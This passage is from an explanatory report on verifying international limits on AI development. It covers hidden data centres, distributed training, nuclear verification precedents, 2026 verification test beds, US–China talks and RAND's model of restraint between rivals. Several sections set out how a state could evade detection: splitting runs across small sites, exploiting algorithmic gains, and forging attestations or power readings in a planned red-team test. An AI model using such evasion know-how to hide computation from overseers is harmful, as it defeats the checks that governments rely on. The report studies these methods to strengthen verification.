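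Building an underwater data centre would be much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of which can lay the necessary power cables, and few shipyards could build the pressure-resistant containers. Satellites and ship-tracking data could be used to monitor these ships and shipyards. Teague and colleagues conclude that underwater data centres are possible but considerably less likely than hidden sites on land, where maintenance is easier and construction attracts less attention.

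### Many small sites and falling compute needs

A state might also divide one training run among many small sites, which the Oxford researchers included in their pessimistic assumptions. In 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten listed training over slow connections among the trends that could undermine detection, but did not measure its progress.

The transfer times give some reason for concern. In the earlier example, pods that combined compressed results every 500 steps needed nine days for all their transfers at 10 megabits per second. An ordinary one-gigabit connection would need just over two hours, so the connection would not be an obstacle. Neither source shows whether a frontier-sized model trained this way would be as good.

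Dividing a run also gives the Verifier more sites to find. Suppose a run uses 32,000 chips at 32 sites, and the Verifier has an independent 5 per cent chance of finding each site. The probability of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.95³², or about 81 per cent. With a 2 per cent chance per site, it would be 48 per cent. Dividing the run therefore helps the violator only if the chance of finding each site falls faster than the number of sites grows. Evidence from satellite images suggests that this happens somewhere below 10,000 chips. Discovering one site might lead investigators to others through shared suppliers or staff, but it might expose only a small part of the project.

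Better algorithms erode detection even if nobody divides the run. The next table applies the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP:

| Years from now | FLOP needed for what takes 10²⁶ today | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10,700 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 400 |

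After little more than a year, the run would fit in a site too small for satellites to detect reliably. Faster chips would shorten that time. An agreement to halt development would set much lower limits, and a run at those limits would fit in such a site from the start.

This calculation applies to a fixed level of capability. A state trying to overtake the leading legal developers would need more computing power as they did, so its site might stay large enough to find. Violators are also easier to detect when they are less careful. Koopmanschap and Barten think most sites with 10,000 chips or more can be found if nobody tries to hide them. They don't rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they expect the largest to be difficult to hide.

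If governments tracked every new chip, the search for hidden ones would have to succeed only once, when the treaty began. Hidden chips would gradually break down, but better algorithms would make those that still worked more useful, so a group too small to matter at first could become a serious violation without adding more chips. For example, 1,000 H100s can perform about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate for three years, that much computation would achieve what takes more than 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP today.

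## Nuclear disarmament verification research as a model

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with hidden facilities for decades, and AI verification researchers often look to their field for methods. Amodo, for example, names as inspiration Project Vela, which developed ways to detect nuclear tests from far away, and the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's explosions. Three later programmes studied how a state could prove that it had given up a warhead, or the plutonium from one, without revealing how the warhead was built.

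| Programme | Years | Participants | Subject | Effect on treaties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vela | From 1959 | United States | Detecting nuclear explosions at a distance | Supported the 1963 test ban and later ones |
| Joint Verification Experiment | 1988 | United States, Soviet Union | Measuring the size of an explosion on site | Helped two treaties to ratification in 1990 |
| Trilateral Initiative | 1996–2002 | United States, Russia, IAEA | Checking plutonium from weapons | None; left an unused model agreement |
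| UK–Norway Initiative | From 2007 | United Kingdom, Norway | Following a warhead through dismantlement | None |
| International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification | From 2014 | More than 25 countries | Monitoring dismantlement with many states taking part | None |

### Detecting and measuring tests

The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, began Project Vela in 1959. The project paid for seismographs around the world and for research on telling underground nuclear explosions from earthquakes. It also developed satellites to detect explosions in space and, later, in the atmosphere. The first two satellites went into orbit in October 1963, the month the treaty banning all but underground nuclear tests took effect.

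The United States could do most of the work of verifying the early nuclear test bans without Soviet help. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), verification relied mainly on sensors owned by individual states and private organisations. An international network planned to have 300 sensors has since detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests, although the comprehensive ban it was built for has never entered into force.

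The Joint Verification Experiment required the United States and the Soviet Union to let each other's scientists measure a nuclear test on their own territory. In 1974 the two governments had agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but they had not ratified the treaty, partly because they disagreed about how to measure an explosion. Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Both teams used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the speed of crushing showed the explosion's size. Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990, along with a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions that lets inspectors bring electrical equipment for measuring large explosions, as well as cameras and local seismographs.

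Other countries can detect the seismic waves from an underground nuclear test without the testing government's cooperation. A training run produces no comparable signal, so AI verification depends much more on access to the site.

### Information barriers

A warhead's radiation can reveal secrets of its design. An information barrier is a device that takes the sensitive measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only whether the object passed.

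The Trilateral Initiative planned to use such devices to place plutonium from American and Russian weapons permanently under IAEA monitoring. In *The Trilateral Initiative*, Thomas Shea describes the four levels of ambition the participants considered. The least ambitious would have covered only unclassified material, and the most ambitious would have tracked warheads once they were removed from their missiles. The participants settled on accepting classified material without trying to prove that it came from a warhead.

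The device would examine a sealed container and check three things:

- whether it held plutonium;
- whether it held at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, as weapons plutonium does;
- whether the plutonium weighed more than an agreed minimum.

Gamma-ray measurements would answer the first two questions, and gamma-ray and neutron measurements together would answer the third. Suppose a container holds 4 kilograms of plutonium with a ratio of 15 to 1, and the agreed minimum is 2 kilograms. The inspectors would see a pass, from which they would learn that the ratio was at least 10 and the weight at least 2 kilograms, but not either exact figure.

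By November 2001 the two countries were close to agreeing on a model treaty text. The new administrations of George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin were less interested, and in 2002 the participants declared the project a success and ended it. Each country was then supposed to negotiate its own agreement with the IAEA, but *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a seminar report by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, records that those talks never took place. Engineers demonstrated a prototype of the device in 2009.

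The project's final report found no technical problem that would have prevented the IAEA from doing the work. At the Vienna seminar, however, Shea said that the participants had never resolved how both sides could trust the same instrument. The inspectors may suspect that an instrument supplied by the host always shows a pass, while the host may suspect that one supplied by the inspectors secretly stores the measurements.

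Britain and Norway tried to solve this by jointly designing an information barrier, which used standard electronic parts and showed a green or red light. According to Norway and the United Kingdom (2010), the inspectors could ask the host to swap any module before use and then take the removed one away to examine. After use, they could also examine every part except the one that had processed the secret data.

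Progress was slow, even though the device had to check for only one thing. The first version recognised radioactive cobalt, which stood in for plutonium. In 2012 the engineers tested a later version on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, and then had to improve its accuracy. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that after eight years the device could identify weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but was still a research tool.

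Harack expects AI verification to have an advantage here, because both sides can examine every byte of a program, while nobody can be sure what a human inspector will remember. The British and Norwegian engineers could examine their software too, and wrote it in two programming languages to see which version was easier to check. But both sides also have to know that the hardware runs the program they examined and does nothing else, and an AI chip is far more complicated than a radiation detector.

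### Declarations and managed access

Nuclear inspections usually begin with a declaration, in which a state reports what it has and where. Inspectors then check the declaration, and its contents limit what they can confirm. For example, an information barrier cannot test whether a warhead contains enough plutonium if the host state refuses to declare a minimum amount.

To check a declaration, inspectors may have to enter secret buildings. Under managed access, they do so within limits that both sides have agreed. Britain and Norway practised this in 2008 and 2009 using two invented countries. Norway played Torland, which had nuclear weapons, and Britain played Luvania, which did not, so that nobody would have a reason to discuss real British weapons.

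In June 2009 the Luvanian inspectors followed a mock bomb through several days of dismantlement in Norway. Before they entered the secure area, they handed over their phones and watches, notionally changed into clothes from the host, and passed through a metal detector. Covers hid sensitive equipment. The host supplied numbered notepads and reviewed every note. The inspectors put glitter glue on the seals and photographed the random pattern so the host could not replace a seal unnoticed.

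The exercise exposed practical weaknesses. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal. The covers that protected secrets could also have hidden stolen material. At times inspectors outnumbered hosts, which would have allowed some inspectors to take measurements unsupervised. The hosts also learned that several harmless answers can together reveal a secret, and suggested collecting all the inspectors' requests before giving final agreement to any.

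Both teams nevertheless finished with high confidence. The inspectors believed that the same object had passed through every stage, but none of their methods could show that it had been a real bomb at the start. Specialists call this the initialisation problem. AI verification has a similar problem. A hash can show that a model has not changed since its developer declared it, but not that the developer declared the right model.

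A stricter exercise in December 2010 went less well. Norwegian inspectors visited a building at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, where the hosts, under instructions to put security first, withheld the building plans and would not explain how the containers were made. The hosts' ambiguous descriptions led to misunderstandings about what the building was for, and the inspectors left without a workable inspection plan.

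The United States and Britain ran their own exercise in 2010 and 2011. Hauck and Russell's *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (2016) describes how two fictional nuclear powers negotiated over the equipment and then monitored the dismantlement of a warhead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* concludes from their account that confidence in verification is easily disrupted, even between allies. The International Partnership was more hopeful after working through a dismantlement scenario with countries with and without nuclear weapons. Its *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* states that existing types of technology and procedure should make it possible to monitor dismantlement, but that tough challenges remain.

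Managed access has worked in treaties where the inspectors had a simple task. Under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, the host opened the front of a missile and put soft covers over the warheads, so inspectors could count the warheads without seeing their exact shape. Inspectors could count AI chips in much the same way, but they could not determine what the chips had computed by counting them.

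### Comparing warheads without measuring them

A system with an information barrier still collects the secret and must then protect it. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid collecting it. The host shows that a warhead matches a reference warhead that the inspectors already believe to be real, perhaps because they chose it from a deployed missile.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes the procedure and a test of it. A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead to a row of detectors behind it. Each detector contains tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. Thick or dense parts of the warhead block more neutrons, so fewer bubbles form behind them. The bubble pattern therefore shows the inside of the warhead, which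 the inspectors must not see.

To hide the picture, the host exposes the detectors to neutrons beforehand, in private. Each starts with about as many bubbles as a genuine warhead would prevent. Suppose the two sides agree on a total of 1,200 bubbles per detector, the number that the beam would produce with nothing in the way:

| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubbles loaded in secret | 900 | 700 | 400 |
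| Bubbles added through a genuine warhead | 300 | 500 | 800 |
| **Total the inspectors see** | **1,200** | **1,200** | **1,200** |
| Bubbles added through a fake | 300 | 650 | 800 |
| **Total the inspectors see** | **1,200** | **1,350** | **1,200** |

A genuine warhead of any other design would also give 1,200 everywhere, because the host would have loaded different numbers to match it. The inspectors could have predicted the result before the test, so they learn nothing about the design from it.

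Real counts vary by chance, typically by √1,200, or about 35, for a total of 1,200, so the fake's excess of 150 stands out clearly. The variation must not reveal the hidden numbers either, and it doesn't, because the loaded bubbles also come from random neutron hits and so every total varies by the same 35. If the host could load exactly 900 and 400 bubbles, only the bubbles added during the test would vary, by about √300 ≈ 17 in detector A and √800 ≈ 28 in detector C. After many tests, the inspectors could work out the hidden numbers from that difference.

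A dishonest host might load 900, 550 and 400 bubbles, so that the fake also gives 1,200 everywhere. To prevent this, the host has to bring two sets of loaded detectors, and the inspectors decide at random which set goes with the reference warhead and which with the item under inspection. If the set loaded for the fake ends up behind the reference warhead, detector B shows 1,050 instead of 1,200. With one reference and one fake, this trick works half the time. If the host brings new detectors for each round, the probability that it works ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024.

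With more items, the host can do better by replacing all of them except the reference. Philippe and colleagues give the chance of escaping detection in one round as at most

1/n + β(1 − 1/n),

where *n* is the number of items including the reference, and *β* is the chance that a mismatch escapes notice. For ten items and *β* = 0.1, the result is 0.19. Two independent rounds would reduce it to about 0.04. A failed test may also reveal something about the warhead, which gives the host another reason not to cheat.

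Philippe and colleagues tested the method using aluminium and steel cubes in place of a warhead. They used seven detectors to examine one matching object and four altered ones. The method confirmed the match and could identify objects that differed significantly. It has not been used in a treaty, and it depends on a genuine reference, so inspectors would still need a way to confirm that the reference is genuine, which is known as the initialisation problem.

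AI models are much easier to compare, because developers can compare their hashes. The proofs discussed in connection with the Oxford report apply the same principle as the neutron test to harder questions, such as whether a secret model produced a particular answer.

### Baker's study of nuclear verification

Mauricio Baker, who later led RAND's work on the eleven technical problems, published a study of nuclear verification in April 2023. He did most of the work as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. Baker examined treaties that stop countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, limit the American and Russian arsenals, or ban nuclear tests. The strongest widely used verification system for each kind of treaty had no known major failures.

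Some weaker systems failed badly. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under standard IAEA agreements, which concentrated on declared sites. Iraq housed part of its programme in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. Experts have since suggested that the negotiators tended to assume that intelligence agencies would find secret sites, and that most countries could not carry out every step of producing nuclear material on their own. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed how close Iraq had come to a bomb, the IAEA gained wider powers through agreements called Additional Protocols.

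This matters for AI because proposals for AI verification also pay less attention to hidden sites than to declared ones. The good record of the strongest systems is weaker evidence, since few states are known to have tried to evade them. Iran is the only country known to have pursued nuclear weapons under an Additional Protocol. The IAEA discovered undeclared activity there, but had not established the details when Baker wrote. For 2021, the agency was still investigating 60 of the 132 countries with such protocols for undeclared material or activities.

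Baker argues that the main problems of AI verification would be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators overcame if engineers developed affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets and governments set up a limited system that they could extend later. Nuclear verification also started with a limited scope. The IAEA's first inspections covered only research reactors, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

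Precedents such as the superpowers' exchange of base locations support Baker's view that governments can accept considerable intrusion. Baker's rough calculations also suggest that inspecting large data centres would cost about the same as nuclear inspections, or less. But the argument assumes that the first preparation succeeds, and RAND's later list shows that much of that work remained. Baker's argument is therefore more convincing about the politics of verification than about the technology.

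### Where the analogy breaks down

Plutonium, enriched uranium and advanced AI chips are all scarce, hard to make and possible to count. Chips are easier to control in one respect, because fewer companies can make them than can mine and process uranium. But enriching uranium scatters tiny particles that inspectors can collect, and Baker found no obvious equivalent for AI.

Participants in the Trilateral Initiative informally treated a diversion of about 1 per cent of the monitored fissile material as the point at which the strategic balance might change. An AI treaty would need a much stricter standard, because 1 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips would be enough for several very large training runs, and chips can be reused, unlike the plutonium in a bomb. Inspectors who find stolen plutonium can take it back, but because anyone can copy a trained model, they cannot be sure of finding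 every copy.

Chips also have far more civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how this affects arms control in general. It compares missile silos, which are easy to recognise and separate from civilian life, with biotechnology, where the same tank can make beer, vaccines or weapons. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay in the magazine War on the Rocks, draws on this comparison and places AI between the two. A large data centre is as visible as a factory, but it may serve customers, scientists and spies at the same time.

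Some critics reject the nuclear model for AI. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that arms control works by counting and limiting weapons, while AI is a general-purpose capability. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject AI arms control altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. The objection about counting is strong against a treaty on AI as a whole, but weaker against a rule on the largest training runs, because these need thousands of chips that inspectors can count.

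Speed may be the most serious difference. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that AI laboratories can change global security faster than governments can write rules. The IAEA needed about six years after the discoveries in Iraq to agree on the model for its Additional Protocols. If the computing needed for a given AI capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, it will fall by a factor of 729 in six years, and a treaty that took that long to amend would have a computing limit hundreds of times too high.

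### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. They asked for seven inspections a year, and Nikita Khrushchev offered three. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

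Daley points out that seismology could not have produced either number, three inspections or seven. If there were 50 suspicious tremors a year and one was a test, inspecting three randomly chosen sites would have a 6 per cent chance of finding it, and inspecting seven would have a 14 per cent chance. Scientists can calculate these percentages, but governments have to decide how much doubt they will accept. With an AI treaty, they would similarly have to decide how large a hidden training run inspectors must be able to find, and how quickly.

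Opponents of an agreement can exploit the remaining doubt about verification. A state could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of the test ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the work. Daley expects the same pattern with AI, with some objections revealing real flaws and others intended to defeat the treaty.

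Asking for more certainty can make agreement harder. To confirm the size of a training run, inspectors may want records of chips, network traffic and power use. Those records could show a rival how fast a country can expand its computing and which sites serve its military. The country then restricts access, which leaves more doubt, and critics demand more inspections. Better AI analysis may not help, because it can extract more secrets from the same records.

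Daley's proposed remedy is to test the equipment together before governments settle on their negotiating positions. Tests would measure what each device detects and what sensitive information it reveals, so governments would have to base later demands for access on evidence. The main precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, whose members spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the comprehensive test ban treaty's monitoring system, much of it before the treaty existed. Daley acknowledges that work on AI verification cannot take that long and suggests short rounds of testing, which could begin unofficially.

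The other programmes give this idea mixed support. The Joint Verification Experiment led to a treaty's ratification within about two years, but the participating governments had already signed the treaty and wanted to resolve a specific dispute. The Trilateral Initiative produced good technical results and then lost its political backing.

Working together can also lead people to mistake trust in their partners for confidence that they could detect cheating. Norway and the United Kingdom warned of this after the 2009 exercise in Norway, during which relations between hosts and inspectors became friendlier. A test of AI verification should therefore include a team that is actually trying to cheat.

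## The workshops and test beds of 2026

In 2026, some of the people behind these lists and designs met to agree on what to build first. Two companies also began assembling complete systems, and an independent team will try to break one of them.

### Agreeing on a first system

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, initiated a workshop in Berkeley, California. About 40 people from companies, think tanks, universities and non-profits met for two days. Most agreed on a minimum system worth building. Like the system in Cankaya's draft, it combines devices added outside the AI chips with a guarded auditing cluster, so that neither side has to trust the other's chips.

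This choice puts network taps and recomputation ahead of security features inside chips, which would take years to reach data centres. It also makes small demonstrations worthwhile, because engineers can build them from parts already on sale and still learn about the equipment a treaty would need. The participants discussed whether to make the taps from programmable network cards or from FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. Network cards are easier to experiment with, but FPGAs are more secure.

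They stressed security more than any other difficulty. They thought people could easily underestimate how well great powers can break into computers, and any verification equipment might give a spy a new way in. Two weak points are the transfer of confidential records into the auditing cluster and physical access to sensitive parts on both sides.

The field also lacked people and money. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, which sets out a design of this type, attributes slow progress partly to the lack of a shared vision. It invites readers to look for attacks on the design on paper before anyone tries them in a laboratory.

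The participants found almost nobody in mainland China working on verification for treaties, although a wider AI safety community was emerging there. Leading Chinese AI companies mostly did not express serious concern about AI risks in public, and the participants were unsure whether the companies were unconcerned or were being cautious. The shortage of verification experts matters because a Chinese government would want its own experts to examine any device before allowing it into a data centre. The joint Chinese and Western paper by Shih, Song and colleagues is an early step towards building a group of such experts.

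### Proving which model is running

A larger meeting, the AViD workshop, took place on 17 May. FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, two American research non-profits, held it alongside the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a major computer security conference. That brought the subject to security researchers. Experts interviewed by Baker and colleagues said such researchers seldom study an opponent as powerful as a state.

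Proving which version of a model is running attracted particular attention. *AViD Workshop 2026* presents it as achievable with current methods and already useful to companies, whereas most other verification tools have no buyer until governments sign an agreement.

Researchers were already working on several verification methods. Roy Rinberg of Harvard University presented a prototype that repeats a model's work and allows for the small differences between honest runs. Anjay Friedman of RAND led a discussion on how to record a model's inputs and outputs securely and completely. Completeness matters because a Verifier who picks answers at random from a log will never pick one that the Prover left out.

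For a treaty, this would accomplish only part of the first of Baker and colleagues' four tasks. Researchers from the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab discussed a proof that would show how much computation a training run used, which is closer to what a threshold rule requires. Existing proofs of training are far too slow for a frontier model.

The speakers also addressed flaws in the equipment itself. Adam Chlipala of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that formal verification, if it became cheaper, could eliminate many vulnerabilities in software and hardware. Quintus Kilbourn of the blockchain company Flashbots discussed the risk that someone could tamper with a chip before it reaches its user, and how open designs would make chips easier to inspect.

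### Amodo's recomputation pilot

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR, the replay method that tolerates small rounding differences, on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. The pilot would bring together two parts that researchers have mostly tested separately. Amodo's account contains no results, though the company has published measurements of individual components, such as its memory-erasure method.

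### Lucid Computing's adversarial test bed

The start-up Lucid Computing is preparing its verification system for test attacks. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute that runs computing clusters. The first version adds equipment to two servers, each with eight H100 chips, while they remain in normal use. It tests claims about where the chips are, how their owner uses them, and which model is loaded on them.

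The system collects evidence in four steps:

1. A small security module starts before the rest of the server. It checks the built-in software of the other parts, gives the server an identity tied to its hardware, and signs the power readings.
2. The server's main processors and AI chips attest to the software and model they are running.
3. A programmable network card and a second device limit the traffic and record measurements of it, but not its contents.
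4. Another computer in the cluster compares this evidence with a signed list of declared jobs. It then issues a receipt linked to the previous one, so that nobody can quietly remove a receipt from the series.

This design relies on the chips more than the Berkeley design does, so Lucid Computing uses several kinds of evidence that a cheater would have to falsify all at once. The design keeps no copy of the traffic, which protects secrets but leaves an auditor nothing to replay. The company plans to develop recomputation separately and test it at its partners' clusters.

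The institute is in charge of the attacks and writes the test plan without showing it to Lucid in advance. Before testing begins, both have to agree on the rules for publication, which require them to publish failures as well as successes. The attackers will try to replace built-in software, forge attestations, falsify power readings, send data by hidden routes and tamper with the equipment. Lucid must then repair every serious flaw they find. The system also has to detect when someone moves the chips without permission or sends more traffic than the limit allows.

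Another target is to estimate how much computing the chips do from their power use, with an error of at most 10 per cent on standard benchmarks. For 16 chips, that error equals the work of 1.6 chips. If the same error applied to a data centre with 100,000 chips, it would equal the work of 10,000, about 30 times what a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs to finish in 90 days. Random errors would partly cancel across that many chips, but a consistent bias would not. Benchmark results are also weak evidence of accuracy when a Prover chooses calculations that use unusually little energy, as in Kimpson and colleagues' tests.

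Lucid Computing says the result will not be a "treaty-grade verification stack". Nobody knows how to extend the system from two servers to 100,000 chips. The hardest parts are managing the number of devices that traffic must pass through and proving that technicians installed them correctly. The system also cannot detect undeclared chips. Sixteen H100s are the largest group that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

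The project's launch announcement has no test results, but it includes findings from a progress review by Amodo. The review found that the underlying algorithms had advanced much further than the systems around them. It rated the security of recomputation servers, the reporting of results, the installation of taps, and physical security and audits as "not on track". Work on attacks against recomputation systems had not started. Tests on working equipment are most useful in these areas, since a simulation cannot show whether a technician can bypass a tap.

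Lucid Computing's *Lab Access Program* lets outside researchers apply to use a cabinet in a working data centre in Sunnyvale, California, for work on power, networks and physical inspection. Access is free if they publish their findings. The site has no large training cluster and none of the fast connections such a cluster uses, so researchers cannot take power measurements there of a real training run on thousands of chips, the most obvious gap in research on power sensors.

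### Money and staff

By early 2025, Baker and colleagues had found a few million dollars in hardware grants, much less than the budget Petrie and Aarne proposed for flexHEGs alone.

In 2026 the funding became more varied. *AViD Workshop 2026* lists quick research grants from the organisers, a programme from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving for people who want to found or join organisations in the field, and a call for proposals from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The institute offers $10,000 for each winning proposal and help finding a team and further funding. Amodo, Lucid and RAND were also hiring engineers to build prototypes. The workshop summary gives no total for these programmes, so it does not show how far they close the gap. Even small hardware tests are expensive. At $30,000 per chip, the 16 H100s in Lucid's test would cost $480,000, not counting any devices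 added to them.

### Whether better tools would lead to an agreement

*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* states that international AI agreements are unlikely to succeed without credible verification. This is plausible for agreements that require real sacrifices, but governments might not sign one even if the verification tools existed.

The Berkeley participants disagreed about whether better verification would make governments more willing to slow AI development. Some argued that people often justify developing AI quickly by saying that rivals would not stop, and that verification would directly address that concern. When an interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause AI that was getting out of control, he wondered whether China would pause too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that he can imagine full restraint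 only with truly reliable verification. Other participants replied that governments currently see more benefit than risk in rapid development, and that being able to check a rival would not change this by itself.

On 28 July 2026, AI company employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, so that it could be slowed if necessary. They did not ask for a pause.

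The statement shows that many people inside the companies want such tools, but not that they agree on how to use them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes several doubts from the signatories' comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the arrangements voluntarily before the government stepped in.

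The Institute for Progress responded with *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, in which Fist, Khan and colleagues treat verification as useful preparation whatever governments decide later. One of their seven areas for action is developing verification technology faster, so that parties who distrust each other can make agreements. They are not sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its costs. They also want the United States to extend its lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations, but China might see that as a reason not to negotiate until it has caught up.

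Their version of pacing would also be hard to verify. Once automated AI research passed a danger threshold, companies would move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. A Verifier would have to know what the research was for as well as how much computing it used, but safety and capability research can run very similar code on the same chips.

### The talks between the United States and China

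In 2026 the US and Chinese governments moved closer to regular talks on AI, but they did not negotiate limits on its development. In September they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue was due to meet by November. Before the presidents met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

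The main announced result was the understanding on human control of military AI. TechRadar points out that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major military actions and how much human involvement is enough. No instrument can check compliance until they do. Trump also said that the two countries favoured at least minimal safety measures for AI. When asked what that meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

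China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. A few days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent abroad. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports. The presidents were due to meet again in mid-December, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

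Missing technology does not seem to have held these talks back. American officials said they wanted to preserve their country's lead, an objection that would remain even if inspectors could detect every violation. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, called an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Governments may avoid discussing limits partly because they know they could not verify them. The public record cannot settle this, because no government has yet had the option of limits it could verify.

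Verification might be useful sooner for the incident channel. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's computers, the Chinese government would need some reason to believe it was an accident. Records from a network tap could help show which instructions the agent had received, although the United States would have to reveal some of them. The governments would also need to learn of such incidents. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA in October that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents.

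### RAND's model of restraint between rivals

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026) examines the same dependence on domestic rules with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others choose. Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon modelled two states racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people across a wide range of tasks. Each state first chooses how closely to oversee its own AI industry. Then, until AGI arrives, the states repeatedly decide whether to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret.

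In the model, a state that cannot see what its own companies are doing cannot prove its compliance to a rival. Restraint can also fail even when both states prefer it, because each doubts that the other will make its industry transparent. The outcome depends on whichever state finds transparency more burdensome, so RAND suggests that states consider helping a rival build its oversight system.

American oversight at the end of 2026 fell well short of this. On 3 December, six companies that had signed an accord with the Trump administration agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. They also said they would "aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor that a company chooses and pays gives a foreign government little assurance.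 The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, would go further by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents to the government within 72 hours, according to Fist and colleagues.

Sytsma and Moon also found that verification loses force when AGI seems imminent, because little time remains to punish a cheat. A calculation much simpler than theirs shows why. Suppose that cheating brings a gain *G*, and that a rival who discovers it abandons the agreement, which costs the cheat *L* per month until AGI arrives. With *M* months left, a chance *q* of detection and a delay of *d* months before the discovery, cheating does not pay if

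q × L × (M − d) > G.

If *G* is 10 and *L* is 1, the chance of detection has to exceed these values:

| Months until AGI | Violation discovered at once | Violation discovered after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25% | 29% |
| 20 | 50% | 71% |
| 12 | 83% | Cannot deter |
| 8 | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |

With eight months left, a cheat certain to be caught would lose only 8, which is less than the gain of 10. A treaty that lets the Prover hold back its records for six months does little harm with 40 months left but removes the deterrent with 12 left. The real numbers are unknown, and the gain from cheating might grow as AGI approaches.

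Fear of an accident can partly replace detection. If the cheating state expected the greater risk of catastrophe from its own reckless development to reduce its net gain from 10 to 4, a 33 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter it, assuming 12 months left and immediate discovery. This does not help against a state that thinks it can reach AGI safely and wants only to get there first.

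RAND therefore recommends arrangements that link a state's treatment after AGI to its conduct beforehand. States might, for example, promise to share the benefits of AGI only with those that had complied. Whoever controlled AGI by then would have to keep that promise, and that might be a state that had cheated successfully. RAND advises states to develop these arrangements early, while the threat of detection and punishment can still support them.
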